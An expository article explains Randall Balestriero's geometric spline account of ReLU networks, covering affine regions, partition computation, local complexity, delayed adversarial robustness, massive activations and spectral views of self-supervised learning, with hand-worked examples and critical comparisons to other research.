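# Randall Balestriero's geometric account of deep networks, compared with circuit-based interpretability

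## A deep network as a function made of affine pieces

Deep neural networks, the models behind most of today's artificial intelligence, are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose settings are learned from data. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it, but can't tell from the numbers alone why it gives the answers it does. Interpretability research tries to explain this. One large branch takes a trained network apart into features (properties of the input that the network represents) and circuits (groups of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation). Randall Balestriero, a machine learning researcher, and his co-authors start instead with the whole network as a mathematical function. For a wide class of networks, this function has an explicit geometric form that one can write down, draw and compute with.

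According to his Brown University profile, Balestriero began his doctorate at Rice University under Richard Baraniuk in 2016 and joined Meta's AI research lab in 2021 as a postdoctoral researcher with Yann LeCun. He is now an assistant professor of computer science at Brown (Brown CS News, 2024).

### Layers, neurons and regions

A network takes in a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix W of weights, adds a list b of biases, and applies an activation function σ to every entry, so the first layer outputs σ(Wx + b). The entries of a layer's output are its neurons. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps until the network's final output fits the training examples.

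The part Wx + b is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Composing affine maps gives another affine map, so without the activation function a network of any depth would be a single affine map. The most common activation is the ReLU, max(u, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A ReLU has one kink and is otherwise straight, and the whole geometric account follows from that. Suppose we know, for some input, which neurons are on and which are off. A neuron that is on passes its value along unchanged, and one that is off contributes zero, so nothing nonlinear is left. Every input with the same activation pattern therefore goes through the same affine map. Call the set of those inputs a region, ω. For every x in ω,

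f(x) = A_ω x + c_ω

where the matrix A_ω and the vector c_ω depend on the region and on nothing else about x. The regions together form a partition of the input space. Because a ReLU never jumps, the maps on neighbouring regions agree where the regions meet. A function of this kind is an affine spline, the many-dimensional relative of a graph that joins dots with straight lines.

Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) make this their central claim in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, a survey for mathematicians of about a decade of work. They say networks are hard to analyse because, while "locally simple, they are globally complicated". Within its region, the formula gives the network's output exactly, however far x lies from any reference point.

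### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

and let the output be f = 2h1 − h2 + 0.5. The first neuron switches on and off along the line x1 + x2 = 1, the second along the line x1 = x2. These two boundaries cross and leave four regions.

| Neurons on | Region | f(x) on that region |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2 | x1 + 3x2 − 1.5 |
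| h1 only | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 < x2 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 1.5 |
| h2 only | x1 + x2 < 1, x1 > x2 | −x1 + x2 + 0.5 |
| neither | x1 + x2 < 1, x1 < x2 | 0.5 |

At the point (2, 1) both neurons are on, with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the network's output is 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. The affine map in the top row gives 2 + 3 − 1.5, which is also 3.5. Along the line x1 = x2, the top two rows both reduce to 4x1 − 1.5, so the two pieces join there.

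The coefficients come from multiplying the weight matrices after setting the rows of the "off" neurons to zero. With both neurons on, 2 times (1, 1) minus (1, −1) gives (1, 3). With h2 off, the second term disappears, leaving (2, 2). Crossing one boundary switches one neuron on or off, so neighbouring maps are never independent. Here they differ by exactly the weights of h2.

Now add a neuron in a second layer, ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). As a function of h1 and h2 its boundary is the straight line h1 + h2 = 1. In the original plane it looks different:

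- Where both first-layer neurons are on, h1 + h2 equals 2x1 − 1, so the boundary is the vertical segment x1 = 1 between (1, 0) and (1, 1).
- Where only h1 is on, the boundary follows x1 + x2 = 2, up and to the left from (1, 1).
- Where only h2 is on, it follows x1 − x2 = 1, down and to the left from (1, 0).
- Where neither is on, h1 + h2 is zero and there is no boundary at all.

The result is one continuous line that bends at (1, 1) and (1, 0), where it crosses the first layer's boundaries. It splits three of the four regions in two, so the plane now has seven regions.

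### Max-affine splines and templates

Researchers already knew before 2018 that ReLU networks are piecewise affine, and had been counting the affine regions since at least 2014. In *A Spline Theory of Deep Networks*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) proved more specifically that each layer built from max-affine splines is a max-affine spline operator, which has one max-affine spline for each output. A max-affine spline takes several affine functions and returns the largest of their values at a given point. A ReLU neuron is a max-affine spline because it returns the larger of 0 and w·x + b. So is max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch.

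This form is attractive because nobody has to specify the partition, whose boundaries fall wherever one affine function overtakes another. Balestriero and colleagues point out that fitting an ordinary spline with freely movable breakpoints is a hard combinatorial problem even in one dimension, and it is unclear how to set the problem up in two. A network avoids this problem because training the weights moves the boundaries and the slopes together.

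The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU, leaky ReLU or absolute-value activations and the usual kinds of pooling. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018), the extended version, applies the same analysis to other architectures, including networks with skip connections.

The whole network, though, is usually not max-affine, even when every layer is. At (2, 1) in the small example, the largest of the four affine maps in the table is 2x1 + 2x2 − 1.5, which gives 4.5, but the network outputs 3.5 because of the weight of −1 on h2. A max-affine function is convex, and negative weights after the first layer destroy convexity. If those weights are all non-negative, the whole network is max-affine too.

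For a classifier, the formula can be read as something like an explanation of the output. The network computes one score per class and picks the highest. The row of A_ω for the class "cat" has as many entries as the image has pixels, so it can be viewed as an image too, and the cat score is the inner product of that row with the input, plus a constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk call these rows templates and connect them to the matched filter of signal processing, the optimal detector for a known signal in white noise. Unlike the textbook matched filter, the template depends on the input, so an image in a different region is compared with a different template. They also added a training penalty that pushes the templates of different classes to be orthogonal, and reported better accuracy and less overfitting on standard image sets such as CIFAR100.

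A template accounts exactly for how an image got its score, but it holds only inside one region. That region may be very small, so a barely altered photograph can have a somewhat different template. The template is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which interpretability researchers had long been plotting as a "saliency map". The spline theory clarifies what such a map is, but it doesn't explain why the template looks as it does.

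### How later layers subdivide the regions

The 2018 work left the shape of the partition largely open. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, showed that each layer divides its input space into a power diagram. This is a generalisation of the Voronoi diagram, which assigns each point to its nearest centre. A power diagram also gives each centre μ an offset r, and assigns x to the centre with the smallest |x − μ|² − r.

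Setting r = 2b + |μ|² links the adjusted distance to neurons, because the distance then expands to |x|² − 2(μ·x + b). The term |x|² is the same for every centre, so the centre with the smallest adjusted distance has the largest affine function μ·x + b, which is the function a max-affine spline selects. For h1 in the example, the two centres are (0, 0) and (1, 1), both with r = 0, and the boundary x1 + x2 = 1 is the line halfway between them.

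Each later layer subdivides the regions formed by the layers before it. The first layer applies a single affine map to each of its regions, so the second layer receives each region as a flat, convex piece. The second layer's boundaries cut that piece along straight lines, and the cuts are still straight when mapped back to the input space. Every later layer does the same. The regions therefore remain convex polytopes at any depth, and boundaries bend only where they cross boundaries from earlier layers.

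Balestriero and colleagues also give a formula for the angle θ of each bend, cos θ = |α·α′| / (|α||α′|), where α and α′ are the vectors perpendicular to the boundary on either side of the bend. For the second-layer neuron above, these vectors are (1, 1) and (2, 0) at the upper bend, so the angle is 45 degrees, as it is at the lower bend. In a network that sorts inputs into two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", the decision boundary is the last neuron's boundary, folded by all the layers before it, so the formula measures how sharply the decision boundary turns.

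In one of their measurements relevant to the templates, more and more training images lay close to the edges of their regions as training on CIFAR10 progressed.

### Computing the partition

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for computing the regions of a real network exactly on a flat two-dimensional slice through the input space. The slice is typically the plane through three chosen images.

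1. Mark out a polygon in the plane and draw the boundaries of the first-layer neurons across it, as straight lines.
2. Find all the points where the lines cross, join them into a graph, and search the graph for closed loops. Each loop encloses one region.
3. For every region, work out the affine map that the layers so far apply there, and use it to carry the next layer's boundaries back into the slice.
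4. Repeat the search inside each region, layer by layer, until the last.

SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a single layer of 1,000 neurons with about 8,000 inputs. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The authors replaced max pooling with average pooling in these tests to keep the computation simple.

On the same slice through a set of handwritten digits, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 regions, while a convolutional one with 39,780 had 8,814. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at many positions in the image, so one set of weights cuts the space many times. However, a plane covers very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. Humayun and colleagues found that their statistics varied little between randomly oriented slices through the same point, which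 is some evidence, but not proof, that the rest of the space is similar.

### Putting the formula to use on an image generator

A classifier takes a picture as input, whereas an image generator produces one from a short list of random numbers. If the generator is an affine spline, it maps each region ω of its input space to a flat patch in the space of possible pictures, scaling the region's volume by √det(A_ωᵀA_ω). Samples are more densely packed where this factor is smaller. This is how a generator trained on an uneven collection of photographs reproduces the unevenness.

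Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *MaGNET*, used the stretch factor to sample a generator's outputs more evenly. They draw a large pool of random inputs, compute the factor for each, and then resample from the pool with probabilities proportional to the factors. This needs no retraining or labels. For StyleGAN2, a face generator, a pool of 250,000 was enough. Applied to the part of StyleGAN2 that controls style, the procedure moved the split between female and male faces from 67–33 to 60–40.

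The authors describe this as a 41.2% reduction in gender bias, which is correct for the gap, which fell from 34 points to 20. The 2024 survey mistakenly reports this as 41% more male faces. Their share rose from 33% to 40%, an increase of about a fifth.

So the effect is real but partial, and Humayun and colleagues explain why. Spreading samples evenly over the pictures a generator can make balances an attribute only if the attribute's variants take up equal volumes there. StyleGAN2's style space roughly ensures this, but other spaces may not. With a second generator, trained on celebrity portraits, the procedure also produced more pictures that were not celebrity faces, because it samples from regions where the generator had learned its subject badly.

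### How far the exactness reaches

For one input the exact map costs almost nothing. Run the network once, note which neurons are on, and multiply the matrices. The whole partition is another matter. By a classical result, m hyperplanes in general position divide a space of n dimensions into

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

pieces, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. Two lines in the plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Three give 7, as many as the bent boundary left in the example. When there are no more neurons than input dimensions the sum is 2^m, so a single layer of 100 neurons reading a digit image of 784 pixels can have 2^100 regions, or about 10^30. Depth can push the maximum up exponentially, because folded boundaries can cross one another many times.

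Networks in practice have far fewer regions than that maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that for random weights, under conditions on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)^n / n!. This bound depends on the total number of neurons N, the number of inputs n (with N at least n), and a constant T, but not explicitly on the number of layers.

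They then tried to break the pattern by training. A network with three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs should have about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. They trained it for 2,000 epochs to memorise random labels on random points, a task that extra regions ought to help with, and the count grew by no more than a small constant factor. They argue that a neuron creates many regions only if its input repeatedly crosses the same threshold, which requires very large or very finely coordinated gradients, and gradient descent doesn't seem to find either easily.

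Hanin and Rolnick also distinguish regions where inputs share an activation pattern from regions where they share an affine map. Inputs with the same activation pattern always form a convex set, but several such sets can share one affine map. If the second-layer neuron in the example were the network's only output, that output would be zero across four different activation patterns. For typical weights, the two kinds of region are nearly equal in number.

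Their result supports the hope that trained networks are simpler than they might be, but the partition still has too many regions to list, since N^n is astronomical once n reaches the hundreds. Researchers instead look at slices of the partition, or at statistics such as local complexity, which counts the boundaries near a given input.

Balestriero and colleagues also write that the formulas for the affine maps and the fold angles become "unwieldy for more than two layers", and they list simplifying them as an open problem. A computer can multiply out the matrices for any one region at any depth, but there is no usable expression from which a person could reason about how the weights shape the partition.

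The piecewise affine description is no longer exact when the activation function is smooth. A ReLU multiplies its input by either 0 or 1, but the Swish activation multiplies it by a number that varies continuously between the two, so no region has one fixed affine map. According to the survey, its results extend to such functions through a probabilistic version of the theory, in which a neuron's output is an average over affine pieces instead of a choice of one. An affine spline can also approximate a smooth activation as closely as desired.

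Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to describe this way. Their attention layers compute weights from the input and use them to average vectors that also come from the input. This multiplies the input by a function of itself, which is not an affine operation however finely one divides the space. Balestriero and colleagues concede that their analysis "does not fully cover some very recent methods, most notably transformer networks". They respond that most of a transformer's learnable parameters are in ordinary layers between the attention steps, and that the spline tools apply to those layers. The tools do apply when the activation in those layers is piecewise affine, and they give an exact map from the input of one such block to its output, but no single A_ω describes the whole computation from the prompt to the model's answer.

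## Local complexity and how regions move during training

Every training step changes the weights a little, which moves the region boundaries. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported that in many different networks these boundaries move away from the data late in training and gather near the decision boundary. They use this movement to explain grokking and an effect they were the first to describe, in which a network becomes resistant to adversarial examples long after it has become accurate.

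### Grokking and adversarial examples

Grokking is generalisation that begins long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers learning modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. The networks soon got every training example right but began to get new sums right only much later in training.

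An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the network get it wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way to find one. It computes how the network's error depends on each number in the input, nudges every number in the direction that raises the error, pulls back any number that has moved further than a set radius ε, and repeats.

Most image classifiers show no grokking on ordinary test images, because test accuracy rises roughly together with training accuracy. Humayun and colleagues asked whether accuracy on other inputs would rise later. After each training step, they made new adversarial versions of the test images, with ε between 0.03 and 0.20, and measured the network's accuracy on them. They trained one of their networks, the 18-layer classifier ResNet18, on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy on the adversarial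 images started to rise only after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it almost equalled its test accuracy.

They call this delayed robustness. It is grokking only in an extended sense, because this network's ordinary test accuracy improves without delay. The "always" in the title depends on using the word in that sense.

### Counting the boundaries near an input

To connect robustness to the partition, one needs to know how finely the network divides the space around a given input. Local complexity estimates this by counting boundaries:

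1. Choose P random directions at right angles to each other, and step a distance r from the input both ways along each. These 2P points are the corners of a small frame around the input.
2. Compute the value that each first-layer neuron receives, before the ReLU, at every corner. If it is positive at some corners and negative at others, the neuron's boundary cuts the frame. Count such neurons.
3. Pass the corners through the layer and repeat the test on the next layer's neurons.
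4. Add up the counts from all the layers.

Take the example network from the previous section, with its two first-layer neurons and the second-layer neuron ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). Around the point (1, 1), with r = 0.1 and the two axes as directions, the neurons receive these values:

| Corner | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 − x2 | h1 + h2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
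| (1, 1.1) | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The values in the first column never change sign and those in the other two do, so the local complexity near (1, 1) is 2. The two boundaries there cross, making four regions. If they didn't cross, they would make three regions, but the local complexity would still be 2. Around (2, 1), the three values stay within 0.2 of 2, 1 and 2, so none changes sign and the local complexity is 0.

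In the first layer the test is exact, because a flat boundary cuts the frame only if the frame has corners on both sides of it. In later layers the test is approximate, because earlier layers may have bent the neighbourhood, and the test treats it as the straight-edged shape spanned by the transformed corners. Humayun and colleagues measured this distortion in a convolutional network and found that it grew almost exponentially with depth for large r but stayed low for r up to 0.014. They mostly used r = 0.005 and P = 25. For a small MNIST network, they also compared the count with the exact number of regions from SplineCam at 20 points during training, and the two curves rose and fell together. This supports using the count to follow trends, but it is weaker evidence for the absolute numbers in deep networks, where nobody has an exact count for comparison.

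### Descent, ascent and migration

The clearest case is a ReLU network with four layers of width 200, which Humayun and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. At first, the local complexity around the data falls. This first descent depends on the initial weights and disappears when they are much larger than usual. Local complexity then rises as region boundaries crowd around the training and test points, generally until the network fits its training data. After about 10,000 steps it falls again, and at around the same time the network starts to resist adversarial examples.

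During the second descent, local complexity also falls around random points, so the region boundaries had to be moving somewhere the measurements missed. SplineCam pictures of a plane through three training digits showed them collecting along the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the digits. Humayun and colleagues call this movement region migration. In a related network, two squares near the decision boundary held 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same area away from it held about 33,000 and 32,000.

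They trained that related network from initial weights eight times the normal size, a known way to produce grokking on MNIST, and both test accuracy and robustness emerged late in training. Robustness rose in waves, and at each peak the region boundaries were packed more tightly around the decision boundary.

Two of their experiments used transformers. In one that learned modular addition, local complexity fell as the network grokked. The other was a small 12-layer GPT language model that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Letters can't be changed by small amounts, so the attack altered the vectors that represent them inside the model. The second descent in local complexity began shortly before test accuracy peaked and continued while robustness at ε = 0.03 improved. Both transformers use GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so they have no exact regions. Local complexity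 here counts neurons whose input changes sign, and it covers only the layers between the attention steps.

Large regions around the data don't guarantee robustness, because a small change to the input can still alter the answer if the affine map on a region is steep. Patel and Montúfar (2024) partly connect the regions to robustness in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They define local complexity slightly differently, as the average density of region boundaries over the data when a little random noise is added to the biases. They prove that, up to some correction terms, the network's average slope at the data is at most the local complexity times a factor that depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a change.

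When Patel and Montúfar repeated the MNIST experiment, local complexity fell late in training and robustness rose, as in the original. But with the standard initial weights, the average slope sometimes increased during training, so a fall in slope can't fully explain the robustness.

### How far "always" holds

The title's claim fails for networks with batch normalisation, a very common component of image classifiers. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, robustness to adversarial examples no longer emerged late in training. They list the effect as absent or greatly delayed for ResNet18. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising.

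An earlier theorem explains why. During training, batch normalisation takes the value w·z that a neuron computes from its input z, subtracts the mean μ of that value over the current batch, and divides by the standard deviation. The neuron's boundary is then the set where w·z = μ. The average squared distance from the batch to any boundary w·z = c is the average of (w·z − c)² / |w|², which is smallest when c = μ. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022) used this in *Batch Normalization Explained* to prove that batch normalisation places each layer's boundaries as close to the data as shifting can bring them. If a batch consisted of (2, 1) and (3, 2), the boundary of h1 in the example would move from x1 + x2 = 1 to x1 + x2 = 4, midway between the two points. Region migration moves boundaries away from the data.

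The theorem assumes that the network learns no further shift after normalising. Most networks, however, learn a shift β and a scale γ, which let a boundary move off centre again. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* that a ReLU neuron's boundary moves to −β/γ times the spread of the batch, measured from the batch's centre, whatever the neuron's original bias. Boundaries can therefore move away from the data, but in the networks they trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, boundaries still cut small windows around the data more often with batch normalisation than without it.

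This is a large exception. Balestriero and Baraniuk wrote in 2022 that almost all high-performing networks used batch normalisation. Transformers generally use layer normalisation instead, which rescales each example using its own mean and spread, so it doesn't tie boundaries to the centre of a batch.

Other choices only change when migration happens. Larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more training data all brought it forward, while more randomly labelled data, which a network can only memorise, delayed it. Robustness to corrupted images, as opposed to adversarial ones, can appear early in training. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports that the early layers of a ResNet-18 respond most similarly to clean and corrupted versions of an image early in training, and less similarly later.

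Given these limits, "always" is best read as a summary of the settings that Humayun and colleagues tried. They don't prove that migration must happen, and they acknowledge that "a theoretical justification behind the double descent behavior is lacking". It makes sense that most of a spline's pieces would end up where the function bends most, which for a classifier is at the decision boundary, but they don't know why this takes the network so long.

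### Norm minimisation as a rival explanation

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, offers an explanation of the timing that doesn't involve regions. It relies on weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights that many training recipes add to the error. A large network can usually fit its training data perfectly in many ways. These fits all have the same error, but the penalty is lower for those with smaller weights. Musat proves that after reaching a perfect fit, training moves through the set of perfect fits in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. The proof assumes a smooth network and squared error, and holds in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay.

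A two-weight model that predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 illustrates the idea. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, and its weights start at w1 = −1 and w2 = 1. Within about ten steps they reach roughly (0, 2), which fits the example perfectly but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Any two weights that sum to 2 would fit as well, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 1). Weight decay penalizes that sum of squares, so over a few hundred steps it moves the weights to (1, 1), where the model adds correctly. Correct addition comes later than fitting because fitting is fast and the penalty is weak, and a weaker penalty lengthens the delay.

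Musat also simulated the theory's equations for a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 37. Training error was exactly zero from the start, but test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The evidence is strong for modular addition under these conditions, but the theory doesn't cover cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers.

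Grokking also happens without weight decay. In *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained a small transformer on division modulo 96 with cross-entropy and no weight decay. Its training error reached zero at about 5,000 steps, and it generalised at about 100,000. Humayun and colleagues also used no weight decay except in their MNIST experiments, so Musat's mechanism, as proved, can't drive the migration in their ResNet18 or GPT.

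If it were the general cause, stronger weight decay should also make the late phase come earlier, but the evidence is mixed. De Mello Koch and Ghosh found that stronger weight decay made grokking happen earlier. Patel and Montúfar found that it made local complexity drop sooner and end lower in a two-layer network trained on MNIST. Humayun and colleagues found that it could hasten or delay migration depending on the amount, and their summary of the experiments lists a delay when weight decay is raised from 0 to 1.

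The two explanations may still be partly compatible. Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity is at most a constant times R^L, where L is the number of layers and R is the smallest weight norm with which the network could compute the same function. Reducing R therefore lowers this bound. Drawing on other work on grokking, they suggest that local complexity drops late because the weights at first stay close to their initial values, so the partition hardly changes, and training reaches solutions with small weights only later. They offer this as a heuristic and leave the dynamics as an open problem. It would explain a late drop in local complexity, but not the rise before it.

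### Massive activations

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) proposed massive activations as a cause inside the network. These are a handful of entries in a network's hidden layers that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers discovered them in large language models, and Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image classifiers and a simple digit network.

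Their argument starts from the distance between a hidden vector x and a neuron's boundary, |w·x + b| / |w|. If one entry x_k is huge and the neuron gives it a reasonable weight, w·x is huge too, and the vector lies far from the boundary. More precisely, suppose that the remaining entries together have length less than η|x_k|, for some η between 0 and 1. Then the distance exceeds δ whenever

|x_k| > (δ|w| + |b|) / (|w_k| − η|w_rest|)

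where w_rest is the weight vector without its kth entry, and the denominator has to be positive. For h1 in the example, with η = 0.5 and δ = 1, the right-hand side is about 4.8. Any point whose first entry is above 4.8, and more than twice the size of its second, is more than 1 away from that boundary.

Many modern networks have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so a massive entry can persist from one layer to the next. A second theorem uses this to show that no boundary in the network crosses a ball around the input. The theorem requires every neuron in every layer to give enough weight to the same entry, and the size needed for that entry can grow exponentially with depth.

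In the experiments, massive activations, falling local complexity and rising robustness appeared together in a residual network on MNIST, a ResNet18 without batch normalisation, two vision transformers and a small GPT. The transformers kept their layer normalisation, which didn't prevent delayed robustness. Fahradyan and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack, a suite of several attacks. A network can withstand PGD without being robust if its gradients are too small or misleading for the attack to follow. Humayun and colleagues had included one AutoAttack check in their appendix, which also showed robustness rising. However, the suite's only attack that uses no gradients works only on images, so the language models' apparent robustness could still be due to such gradients. The radii were also small, at 0.0025 for the ResNet18 and the vision transformers, compared with at least 0.03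 in the earlier work.

To test for causation, the researchers set the largest activations in trained models to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. "Consistency" is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were originally correct.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Local complexity |
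|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | none | 71.88 | 39.84 | 47.55 |
| | largest 4 | 59.38 | 21.88 | 61.97 |
| | random 4 | 71.72 | 38.75 | 47.20 |
| Small GPT | none | 63.48 | 59.38 | 11.65 |
| | largest 4 | 25.98 | 1.95 | 43.09 |
| | random 4 | 63.67 | 57.30 | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21 | 6.64 | 2,483.28 |
| | largest 6 | 21.09 | 0.98 | 3,255.83 |
| | random 6 | 40.55 | 6.05 | 2,517.70 |

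The local complexity column is good evidence that massive activations keep boundaries away from the data, since removing them brings the boundaries back near the data and removing other activations doesn't. The evidence that they cause robustness is weaker, because removing them also makes accuracy collapse, with the GPT losing more than half of its correct predictions before any attack. Earlier work had found that massive activations act as fixed biases that the rest of the network relies on. Zeroing them therefore does several kinds of damage at once, and a badly damaged model might change its answers easily for reasons unrelated to boundaries.

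Massive activations also can't be the only cause of migration. Fahradyan and colleagues found that in a network without residual connections, massive activations appeared in the first layer and then faded. Humayun and colleagues saw migration in a plain MNIST network that also had no residual connections.

The largest models Fahradyan and colleagues followed through training belong to Pythia, a family of language models released with copies saved throughout training. In versions from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, massive activations grew as local complexity fell and robustness to changes in the word vectors rose. This is the best evidence so far that migration happens in language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text. But the migration came relatively early in training, so the delay in "delayed robustness" is much less visible. They attribute this to the size of the training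 set, which fits the finding that more data hastens migration. The robustness can also be slight. In the table, the attack changed more than 93% of Pythia 160M's predictions with no activations removed.

The theory doesn't yet cover these models, because it leaves out attention and normalisation. Leaving out normalisation is a serious problem because, in the transformers that Fahradyan and colleagues trained, a normalisation step rescales each vector before it reaches the neurons, so no entry can be arbitrarily large where the theorem needs it to be. A massive entry might still help there by shrinking everything else in the vector, including an attacker's changes, but that would need a different proof. Fahradyan and colleagues also don't know what makes massive activations appear during training, so they can't yet explain why migration starts when it does.

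## Spectral embeddings as an account of what self-supervised training learns

Labels are expensive, so many image models learn without them, through self-supervised learning. A training program crops, recolours or blurs each photograph to make two or more versions of it, called views, and adjusts the network to give those views similar embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that the network outputs for an input. To find out what the embeddings contain, researchers usually freeze the network and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them.

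Similarity alone isn't enough, because a network can achieve it perfectly by giving every photograph the same embedding. Each training method prevents this failure, called collapse, in its own way. But Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, showed that three popular methods have closely related optimal embeddings, which can be computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix that records which views belong together. This result describes the outputs that training would produce if it succeeded completely, unlike the spline theory, which describes the function a network computes.

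### Two photographs, four views

Take two photographs, A and B, with views 1 and 2 of A and views 3 and 4 of B. The relation matrix G has a 1 wherever two different views come from the same photograph, and 0 elsewhere. Let D be the diagonal matrix that counts each view's partners, which here is one each. The graph Laplacian is L = D − G, with rows (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1). If the network outputs a single number z for each view, then

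zᵀLz = (z1 − z2)² + (z3 − z4)²

which is the total disagreement between views of the same photograph.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2. For the eigenvalue 0 we can choose the eigenvectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), each of which has 1 for both views of one photograph and 0 for the views of the other. For the eigenvalue 2 we can choose (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), each of which separates the two views of one photograph.

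Any combination of the zero eigenvectors has zero disagreement. One such combination is (1, 1, 1, 1), which is collapse. If the outputs must also have mean zero and variance 1, only (1, 1, −1, −1) remains, up to a change of sign. This embedding merges the views of each photograph and separates the two photographs. The vector (1, −1, 1, −1) has the same variance but a disagreement of 8.

### Three training methods and their classical counterparts

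| Training method | How it prevents collapse | Classical counterpart | Conditions for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Penalises outputs that vary too little or correlate with each other | Laplacian Eigenmaps | Both penalties are exactly zero, and all views have equally many partners |
| SimCLR | Pushes unrelated views apart | Multidimensional scaling, in the style of ISOMAP | Squared error replaces cross-entropy, with a simpler similarity measure |
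| Barlow Twins | Makes each output correlate with itself across views, but not with the others | Kernel canonical correlation analysis | The network serves as the kernel method's feature map |

Laplacian Eigenmaps extends the calculation in the example to several outputs. It traditionally links each data point to its nearest neighbours, whereas self-supervised learning links views of the same photograph. Multidimensional scaling fits embeddings Z so that their inner products ZZᵀ match a given table of similarities, and ISOMAP derives that table from the shortest paths along links between neighbours. Canonical correlation analysis finds the projections of two datasets that correlate most strongly. Balestriero and LeCun call VICReg's counterpart local, because it preserves neighbourhoods, and SimCLR's global, because it fits the similarities between all pairs.

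For VICReg they also solve the ordinary problem, in which the penalties needn't be zero. If α is the weight on the variance and covariance penalties and γ the weight on agreement between views, the optimal embedding of N views consists of the top eigenvectors of

I − (1/N)11ᵀ − (γ/α)L

each scaled by √(Nλ), where λ is its eigenvalue and 11ᵀ is the matrix of all ones. The proof replaces VICReg's original variance penalty with a squared one. In the example, (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue 1, and the two vectors that separate views have eigenvalue 1 − 2γ/α. At γ/α = 0.1 that is 0.8, so a network with three outputs keeps the differences between views almost as strongly as the difference between photographs. Once γ/α reaches 0.5, the view differences vanish.

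Under the conditions in the table, SimCLR's optimal embedding consists of the top eigenvectors of G, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. This requires G to have no negative eigenvalues, but the G above has two. Setting its diagonal to 1, so that every view counts as related to itself, removes them. The optimal embedding is then (1, 0) for both views of A and (0, 1) for both views of B, so it doesn't encode how the two views of each differ.

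These formulas give the embeddings of the training data. They give the network's weights only if the network is linear. In that case, VICReg becomes locality preserving projections and Barlow Twins becomes ordinary canonical correlation analysis. If G also links all images of the same class, both reduce to linear discriminant analysis, a supervised method from 1936.

### What the choice of pairs decides

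A linear probe can fit a task perfectly on the training data exactly when the task's labels are linear combinations of the eigenvectors of G with nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose that views 1 and 3 are in colour and views 2 and 4 are grey. The question "is this photograph A?" has the labels (1, 1, 0, 0), which a linear probe can reproduce from the embedding (1, 1, −1, −1). The question "is this view in colour?" has the labels (1, 0, 1, 0). Because training paired colour views with grey ones, the embedding gives both views in a pair the same value, and the probe's best prediction is 0.5 for every view.

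With a small γ, VICReg would have kept it. Balestriero and LeCun therefore recommend VICReg with weak agreement when the pairs may not suit the later task. But their proof concerns error on the training data, where extra independent outputs make it easier to fit any labels, even random ones. It doesn't establish that the probe would do better on new photographs.

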